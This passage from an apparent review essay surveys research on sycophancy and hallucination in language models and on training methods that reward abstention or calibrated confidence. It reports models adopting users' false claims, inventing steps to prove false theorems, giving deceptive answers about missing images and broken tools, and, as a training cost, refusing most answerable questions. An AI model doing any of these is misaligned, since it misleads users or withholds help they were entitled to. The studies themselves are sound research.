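The same limit applies to the best-known experiments on people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) studied personal advice, such as what to do about a conflict with someone else. The question of who was right in a quarrel doesn't have a checkable factual answer, as a question about a birthday or a drug target does. Sycophantic replies made participants less willing to repair the relationship and more dependent on the model, but participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. A company that trains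 on such preferences therefore has a reason to make its assistant affirm people.

In two open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) removed weights that supported agreement with users' factual mistakes. They found no consistent sign that the same weights supported excessive praise or validation, which is another reason not to treat flattery and factual error as one problem.

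### How agreeing becomes inventing

Sometimes the error comes from the user, who states a falsehood that the model accepts. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein measured how often this happens in 14 open models, using about 42,000 questions with short, checkable answers. They asked each question without a suggestion, with a correct suggestion and with an incorrect one, and worded the suggestions in 21 ways.

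Incorrect suggestions lowered the accuracy of every model. The most harmful wording, which presented the error as a shared belief ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"), cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut it to about 41%. Neither claims about the user's expertise nor telling the model that the user would evaluate its response made much difference. The evaluation warning should have had a larger effect if models were mainly trying to satisfy someone with power over them.

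When a model has to support a user's false claim, it adds an invention to the user's error. BrokenMath, a test by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), asks models to prove theorems altered to make them false. A model that complies must invent at least one step, because no valid proof exists. GPT-5, the best performer when the test appeared, went along with the false theorem 29% of the time. In these cases the model builds a whole argument on the user's one false statement, much like the snowballing that Zhang, Press and colleagues observed after a model's own mistakes.

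Pressure can also build over a conversation. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes tests of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some also swung between accepting and rejecting the same statement within one conversation. These models were old by late 2026, but newer ones also do worse on obscure topics.

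In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They first asked each question neutrally, then had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. For factual questions and puzzles, that answer was wrong. The table shows how often models that hadn't endorsed the pushed answer at the start endorsed it by the end, with extended reasoning switched off.

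| What the user disputes or asks for | Models that adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| A fact that is easy to look up | 1.3% |
| A puzzle answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| A puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| An exact value for a quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| A stance on a contested policy | 13.1% |
| Approval of a personal choice | 77.0% |

The fourth row comes closest to a hallucination made to please someone, because the model asserts a number from the user that has no basis. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never did this, while Gemini 3 Flash did it in 35.6% of conversations. This difference suggests that training can prevent this kind of invention, even when the model has no fact to look up.

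When models adopted a user's wrong answer on the hard puzzles, they usually didn't know the right one. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a model's first replies in other conversations about the same puzzle to estimate whether it could solve that puzzle. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% about puzzles they could not. They therefore rarely gave up a right answer to please the user.

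Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the gap. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98% of the hard puzzles before any pressure, up from 24%, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of those it completed, up from 70%. Under pressure, neither model adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning question. Some of Claude's replies on the largest problems exceeded the length limit, so the test may have missed a few difficult cases. Reasoning also can't supply facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

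The kind of pressure made little difference. Models adopted the user's claim in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated it, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument and 13.2% when the user made an emotional appeal. In 84% of the conversations that ended with the model conceding, it first conceded after the first push.

A model may change its answer because it notices a real mistake, or may change it when asked again without any pressure, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of sycophancy. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared eleven commercial models' replies to pushback with their replies to the same conversation without it. On moral questions, a user's contrary opinion made GPT-5 mini switch sides 38 percentage points more often than the version without pushback, while a mild expression of doubt added only 5 points. For Claude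 Sonnet 4.6, a contrary opinion added 3 points and doubt added 15. Across the models, yielding to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to yielding to doubt.

On arithmetic problems, one model redid its calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A single sycophancy score would count both as changes of answer, so studies that report only such a score can't show how many falsehoods sycophantic behavior has added.

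### Whether preference training creates the habit

If models learned sycophancy from human preferences, they should show little of it before the preference stage of training. Several groups have tested this on open models whose developers published versions from each stage.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. The Perez test measures agreement with a user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice. The table gives averages over the three models.

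| Test | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Perez | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| ELEPHANT | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

On the opinion and advice tests, most of the average increase came before preference training. Fine-tuning on example answers generally brought the largest rise in the advice scores. On the opinion test, SmolLM3's score rose mainly during an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, Tülu 3's rose mainly during fine-tuning, and OLMo 3's rose most after preference training, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On the factual test, the pretrained models yielded most. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

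The training data also suggest that the models were already sycophantic before they were trained on preference pairs. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that made the models more sycophantic when strengthened, then measured how strongly the training texts activated it. In every model, the four collections that activated it most were sets of example answers, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs. The preferences also leaned towards sycophancy, since the preferred answers in the pairs activated the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three models.

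*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to 29 series of models. In most of them, yielding to users appeared before post-training, which could then increase or reduce it. The timing depended on the developer's data. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until fine-tuning, when its score on a measure of yielding to opinions rose from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded in the earliest pretraining version tested.

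Other results suggest a larger role for preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with users more than doubled during the preference stage of OLMo 3 7B's training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found increases of only 2 to 4 points at the same stage of that model's training. The studies measured different behaviour, so both results can be right, but neither gives a general figure for the effect of preference training.

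Part of the disagreement comes from comparing how often answers change. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the strength of a suggestion from how firmly the model held its answer. They define

gap = log p(model's answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A suggestion can change a model's answer only if it shifts the log probabilities by at least the original gap between the model's answer and the suggested one. Suppose one model gives its answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, a gap of 2.1 in natural log units. Another gives them 45% and 30%, a gap of 0.4. A shift of 1.5 towards the suggested answer changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although the suggestion affects both equally. Post-training tends to make models more confident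 in their original answers, so a post-trained assistant can change its answer less often than the pretrained model while being just as susceptible to suggestion.

Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models and found that deferring to claims in the prompt and giving in to objections have different origins. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every post-trained version dropped its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from, even when the two had been equally firm. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as doubtful ones.

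A model could plausibly learn to defer to a claim from predicting text, since a document that attributes an answer to a professor will often go on to use it. Dropping an answer because someone objects seems more likely to be learned in post-training, though it could come from example answers rather than human preferences, since post-training includes both.

These models are also a flawed test of human preference, because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both relied on a language model's judgements for their preference data. OLMo 3 also used comparisons between the outputs of different models. The finished model agreed with users more when the preferred answers came from a more sycophantic model than the rejected answers did, and the effect grew with the gap between the two models, even when the training data had nothing to do with sycophancy. Some of the example answers that Yang, Zehr and colleagues blame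 came from commercial models that had gone through preference training. Human preferences may therefore have entered the open models indirectly, through text written by other assistants.

These studies support a weaker form of the premise. Training on human preferences can amplify sycophancy, but a model can acquire much of it without that training, and removing the preference stage from these open models would leave most of their sycophancy in place.

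### Pleasing a user or learning from one

A user who contradicts a model is sometimes right, and a good assistant should accept a correction from someone with better information. Some of what looks like sycophancy may be this useful ability working badly.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested the idea on four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They added a false claim to questions that the models could answer correctly and varied the claim's source. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

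The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, but the user's false belief influenced them about as much as when the user would read it. This counts against the idea that models agree strategically to win the user's approval. It is weaker evidence about training, because a habit that a model learned from people's rewards could persist when nobody is there to approve, just as the habit of guessing spread to unanswerable problems in experiments by Shi and colleagues.

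Models that resisted users also tended to resist good evidence. Across a mixture of helpful and harmful suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy made models yield less to both users and these sources.

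In the pruning experiment, researchers looked for a shared cause inside two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 512 examples of yielding to a user to calculate which weights most supported that behaviour. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary factual answers and instructions, then set 1,000 of the rest, about one in ten million, to zero. The models became less sycophantic on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their performance on general tests changed little. But they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools, even though the 512 examples included no such sources.

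When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some weights but not all, so training may be able to separate them. Until it does, a measure that stops a model from adopting users' inventions may also make it less likely to abandon its own. Seo and colleagues found a similar imbalance without any such measure. Larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions but no better at recovering from their own errors.

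### Inventions that please nobody

Sycophancy towards a stated belief can't explain the following errors. None of the people who asked about PGGB wanted it to stand for an investment fund. DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai three wrong birthdays, none of which he had suggested. OpenAI's o4-mini got most SimpleQA questions wrong, and those questions contain no opinion for a model to agree with.

Human preference could help explain why a model states a guess as a fact, because an invented answer can please its reader until somebody checks it. This is the 70% case in the worked example, where the confident answer beats an admission of ignorance. The reward models' bias towards stated confidence gives this explanation some support, but it doesn't explain where the guess came from. Preferences between answers contain no information about what PGGB stands for, so they can make a falsehood more likely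 only after the model has produced it.

Human preference doesn't necessarily push a model to bluff. Raters who know the subject can reject a made-up answer, and developers can tell raters to prefer an honest "I don't know". GPT-5 mini is a commercial assistant that has to appeal to users, yet it abstained on most of the SimpleQA questions.

Human preference for reassurance (premise 4) best explains what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer that the model can't check. In the experiments of Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, such suggestions affected about a third of conversations about puzzles the models couldn't solve, but almost none about familiar facts. When the user doesn't suggest an answer, preference more plausibly explains the model's confident tone than the invented content. None of these studies measures what share of all hallucinations comes from either effect, but errors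 are common enough without a suggested answer that preference is a contributing cause and not the main one.

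## What happens when training rewards admitting ignorance

If binary grading teaches a model to guess, the same training with a better score for "I don't know" should make it guess less. Shi and colleagues' experiments couldn't settle this, because they never trained a model on the original problems with a penalty for errors. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it by comparing two versions of training that differed only in the score for abstaining. In both versions, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer −1, but an abstention earned −1 in one and 0 in the other.

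### Three rewards instead of two

Suppose again that a model gives one right answer, six wrong answers and one abstention. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the average is (1 − 6 + 0)/8 = −0.625. The abstention is 0.625 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.375 below it, so training makes abstaining more likely and the wrong answers less likely. Under binary grading, training discouraged both equally. Wei and colleagues also divide the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.70 here, which gives +0.90 for the abstention, −0.54 for each wrong answer and +2.33 for the right one.

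The three-way reward doesn't always favour abstaining. If five answers are right, two are wrong and one is an abstention, the average reward is 0.375. The abstention scores 0, which is below that average, so training discourages it. Training favours an abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing both an abstention and a right answer penalises abstaining, but that isn't true if the group has more wrong answers than right ones.

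The three-way reward also helps with questions that the model has almost no chance of answering, such as a birthday it never saw in training. Under binary grading, a model learns nothing from eight wrong or missing dates, because they all earn the same reward. Under the three-way reward, seven wrong dates and one abstention average −0.875, so the abstention scores 0.875 above average and is reinforced. If all eight dates are wrong, the model still learns nothing, so it has to abstain occasionally before this kind of training can make it abstain more.

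Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of questions, with and without documents. Another language model graded the answers. The table gives averages across the four sets for the tests without documents. The replies not shown in the table were abstentions.

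| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention earns −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

Changing the reward for abstaining cut Llama's wrong answers by about two thirds and Qwen's by more than four fifths. When the models were given documents, wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8% for Llama and from 50.1% to 14.6% for Qwen. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the binary reward invented an answer to nearly all of them.

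Further tests varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
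| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more each time the reward for abstaining rose, which is good evidence that it was responding to the reward. The last increase lost by far the most right answers for each wrong answer it removed. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20.1 points and right answers by 3.7 points. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1 points.

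### Scoring the model's stated confidence

A three-way reward makes the model choose between answering and staying silent. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model answer every question and state its confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking forecasts.

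The Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average RLCR reward is

p × [1 − (q − 1)²] + (1 − p) × [−q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q = p, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors the model's best answer. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27.

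RLCR would not work with every proper score. The logarithmic score penalises a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q), where q is the stated confidence. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0. Under RLCR, that answer also earns 0, but the honest attempt earns an average of 0.09.

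Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which normally require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

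| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the binary reward had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. RLCR almost eliminated that error while lowering accuracy by less than one point. RLCR also makes the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the binary-reward model for the same analysis only reduced its error to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

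An RLCR model never abstains. It will still name a wrong drug target, but if it adds that it is 20% confident, the reader can see the doubt and the answer is no longer a hallucination. This only helps if the reader is shown the confidence figure, or if the developer adds a rule that replaces low-confidence answers with "I don't know".

*CalibraRL* (2026), which uses questions with supplied documents, measures confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, so the model doesn't have to write out a confidence score. However, Cheang and colleagues found that the probability of an answer couldn't distinguish a strong false association from a correct fact. Damani and colleagues found that, on HotpotQA, answer probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. But its calibration error was 0.36, because a model that has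 already reached an answer in its reasoning then writes it with high probability.

### Answering only above a stated threshold

A user may want a guess at a quiz answer but near certainty about a medicine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence level, t, in the prompt and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). Training could in principle teach one model to follow any required confidence level.

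In the first attempt, described in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a random target in each prompt. The attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was, even at 0%, when it should have answered everything.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows how strongly training favours abstaining when a model answers wrongly six times and abstains twice.

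| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Gain for abstaining, with division | Gain for abstaining, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.11 | +1.73 | +0.08 |
| 50% | −1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 90% | −9 | +1.73 | +6.75 |

When a group contains only two different rewards, division gives the same result however far apart they are, so the target does not affect how strongly the model learns from that group. The target has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

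Leaving out the division restores the differences, but a few questions with very high targets can then dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ. This shrinks the large penalties without changing which choice is best, because it scales right and wrong answers equally and leaves an abstention at 0. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model never learned to distinguish the targets.

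The researchers trained two pretrained Qwen3 models on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Models trained with the binary reward, TruthRL's fixed penalty or the earlier threshold method barely responded to the target.

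Wu and colleagues found another way round their failed experiment. They first rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which leaves the best choice at each target unchanged. They then had the model state a confidence q and assumed that it would answer whenever q was at least t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the rewards become

right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

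wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so scoring stated confidence with the Brier score is equivalent to training for every threshold at once, provided a simple rule then compares that confidence with the user's target.

A small model can learn to judge which of its answers are likely to be right without matching a stronger model at mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 68%. But the small model's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.

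### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI took questions from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, and removed all the images. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, The Decoder reported. GPT-5's reasoning version did so 9% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI had given the newer model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that required unavailable hardware or network access. In others, web tools returned errors or OpenAI had removed important content from the user's request. This training was meant to address cases such as questions about missing images, so the test closely resembled the training.

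| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Abstentions on AbstentionBench questions that call for one | 44% | 53% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA, without web access | 46% | 40% |

The gains were much smaller on the last two tests. AbstentionBench includes many kinds of unanswerable question, and SimpleQA tests facts that the model may never have learned. A missing image is probably easier to detect than a missing fact, because the model can check whether the prompt contains an image. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But the pattern is what one would expect if a model learned to report the particular problems included in its training.

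Later models lost some of the improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the reasoning version was more willing than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts had strict rules such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to say that the image was missing, so the model made up a number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a related problem in health conversations, where GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing.

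### What the training costs

A model that learns to abstain may refuse questions it could have answered. This happened most clearly with refusal-aware fine-tuning, which uses example answers instead of rewards. In R-Tuning, the version Wei and colleagues tested, a model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, the developer replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the revised data. Unlike ordinary imitation, this bases the abstentions on gaps in the model's own knowledge.

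When Llama answered without documents, R-Tuning cut its wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5%, but also cut its right answers from 32.1% to 19.9%. The loss was far greater on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the original assistant solved 83.0% and the R-Tuning version solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The abstentions in the training examples may not be the only reason, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also lowered the GSM8K score, to 16.3%.

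Reinforcement learning with the three-way reward avoided this collapse. The TruthRL model solved 84.6% of the GSM8K problems and abstained on 2.7%. Its training scored right answers alongside abstentions, so abstaining on an easy question lost points. Adding R-Tuning's list of unknown questions to the three-way reward did not improve results. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the list going out of date as the model learns.

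But reinforcement learning can also produce a model that refuses almost everything. When Wei and colleagues used simple rules instead of a language model to grade the answers, the trained model got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong, almost none right, and abstained on the rest. Simple rules probably mark many correct answers as wrong because of how the answers are worded, and if answering almost always earns −1, abstaining is the better choice. The result therefore depends on the quality of the grader as well as the size of the reward.

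Lower headline accuracy is harder to avoid. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and whether it had documents. The binary-reward models answered almost every question, including many on which the three-way models abstained, so these losses don't necessarily mean that the three-way models knew less. If both versions knew the same facts, only about 12–22% of the extra answers were right. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so most of the lost accuracy came from guesses that the three-way reward was designed to discourage.

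Results from the other methods support this interpretation. At a target of 0%, where the model should always answer, the larger of the two models trained by He and colleagues scored 64.1% across the eight benchmarks, compared with 64.0% when trained with the binary reward. RLCR also reduced accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA. A developer can therefore reduce a model's confident errors without losing its knowledge.

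A model might also learn to say "I don't know" without judging whether it knows the answer. The R-Tuning model's refusals to answer school mathematics questions look like examples of this, as does the failed threshold experiment, in which the model learned to abstain more often regardless of the target. Similarly, a model may claim that an answerable question lacks necessary information. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore instructs its judge model to separate such replies from ordinary abstentions. Unlike an honest "I don't know her birthday", the reply "the question doesn't give enough information" can be another false statement.

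Models trained this way also show evidence of real judgement about when to abstain. TruthRL's Llama model abstained on 24% of all CRAG questions with documents but on 84.5% of the hardest ones. A study by He and colleagues tested its model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with targets one percentage point apart. As the target rose, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones, and at low targets the number of right answers hardly changed. If the model had simply abstained more often regardless of the question, both would have fallen in proportion.

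This judgement doesn't transfer well to every subject. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, the larger model of He and colleagues could correctly answer about 8% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell short of the targets by an average of 36.8 percentage points, hardly better than the binary-reward model's 37.2. It abstained more often than that model, so it lost fewer points when errors were penalised. But the shortfall implies that it was little better than chance at picking the few questions it could answer, and a program that always abstained would have scored higher. He and colleagues explain that errors on such tests usually come from missing facts, which makes it harder for a model to distinguish the questions it can answer from the rest.

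RLCR's gains also transferred only partly to other tests. Its calibration error was much higher on the six other tests than on HotpotQA, though still less than half that of the binary-reward model. Wu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, but its confidence also became better at separating right from wrong answers on SimpleQA, where its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The model was still far too confident on SimpleQA. Its accuracy was 6% and its calibration error was 0.46, so its stated confidence must have averaged roughly 50%.

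A single reward for a long answer doesn't show which claim was wrong. Wu and colleagues had their model state a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution and combined these into one number for the reward. Multiplying the confidences worked poorly for individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be about right for a bad solution even though every step is overrated. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify its weakest step. With this method, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

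This result may not carry over to long factual answers such as biographies, because their claims can be false independently, whereas the steps in a proof depend on one another. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning version, even without web access, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on LongFact and FActScore, which test detailed answers and biographies. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this improvement came from rewarding admissions of ignorance.

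### What a successful fix says about the cause

The experiment by Wei and colleagues is strong evidence that reward can control guessing. They kept the models, questions and training method the same and changed only the score for abstaining, and the share of wrong answers fell sharply. The common account predicted this, and it would have been evidence against that account if the models had kept guessing as often as before.

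Most of the errors that the three-way reward removed were present before the binary training began, so the binary reward wasn't their original source. Without documents, the Llama assistant was wrong on 53.1% of questions before either kind of reinforcement learning. The binary reward raised this rate by about 10 percentage points, while the three-way reward lowered it by about 33. Meta's earlier post-training may have encouraged some of the initial errors, but this experiment can't show how many.

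The binary reward can also reduce wrong answers. When Llama had documents to read, training with this reward almost eliminated abstention, but the model also learned to find more correct answers, and wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7%. A model can become more skilled while still being rewarded for guessing, so a falling error rate doesn't show that the incentive to guess has gone.

A fix can work without reversing the cause of the problem. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and tries to encourage abstention with a prompt that describes the payoffs and includes norms of humility and truthfulness. If such a prompt makes a model more cautious, the model must already have had some information about its own uncertainty. But that wouldn't show that the model invented answers because it lacked the prompt. Similarly, if rewarding a model for admitting ignorance reduces invented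 answers, that wouldn't show that the lack of such a reward caused them.

The results also fit the account's other premises. Rewarding abstention doesn't supply missing facts. Even after TruthRL, when Llama answered without documents rather than abstaining, about 40% of its answers were wrong. The reward can only teach a model to act on signs of ignorance that it already has or can develop. Wei and colleagues found such signs in the untrained assistant. When they sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, wrong answers fell and abstentions rose. Changing the reward helped much less on SimpleQA Verified, where the Qwen model could barely distinguish questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

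The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. In Llama 3.3 70B, TruthRL reduced the average share of wrong answers across the four question sets from 28.6% to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. This reduction is useful but much smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence for larger commercial systems is weaker, because the GPT-5 system card compares two generations of model rather than two rewards for the same model.

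## What search and answer checking catch and what they miss

Developers can also reduce invented answers without retraining a model, by giving it better material to read or by checking what it writes. An assistant that can search the web can look up what PGGB stands for in the 2024 paper about the program instead of relying on memory.

Engineers call this retrieval. Software turns the user's question into a search, picks out passages that look relevant and adds them to the text that the model has to continue. The model still predicts one token at a time, but its probabilities now depend on the passages as well:

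p(answer | question) becomes p(answer | question, passages)

If a retrieved passage states a birthday that the model never learned, repeating that date is by far the most plausible continuation. Retrieval thus helps make the plausible answer the correct one, as long as the passage is correct and contains the answer.

Web search works very well for short factual questions. Without it, GPT-5's reasoning version got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that with web search the model got 95.1% right. Roughly 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so there is little room left to improve.

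Longer answers to harder questions give a model more chances to make mistakes. It can cite a source that doesn't exist, credit a real source with something it doesn't contain, or make up details the source leaves out.

### Checking cited claims against their sources

HalluHard tests these errors in conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

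Fan and colleagues took 100 conversations in each of the three subjects other than programming and sampled up to five claims from every reply. An automated judge based on GPT-5 mini then looked up the cited source, read the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. A programming reply counted as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called anything that doesn't exist.

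One failed claim was that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires questions to have answers that do not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed the claim.

The table gives the hallucination rates for two models that were near the front in early 2026, both with their default reasoning settings.

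| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered both averages considerably, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 on law or Claude on programming. The averages also mix two units, because the programming figures count whole replies and the others count single claims.

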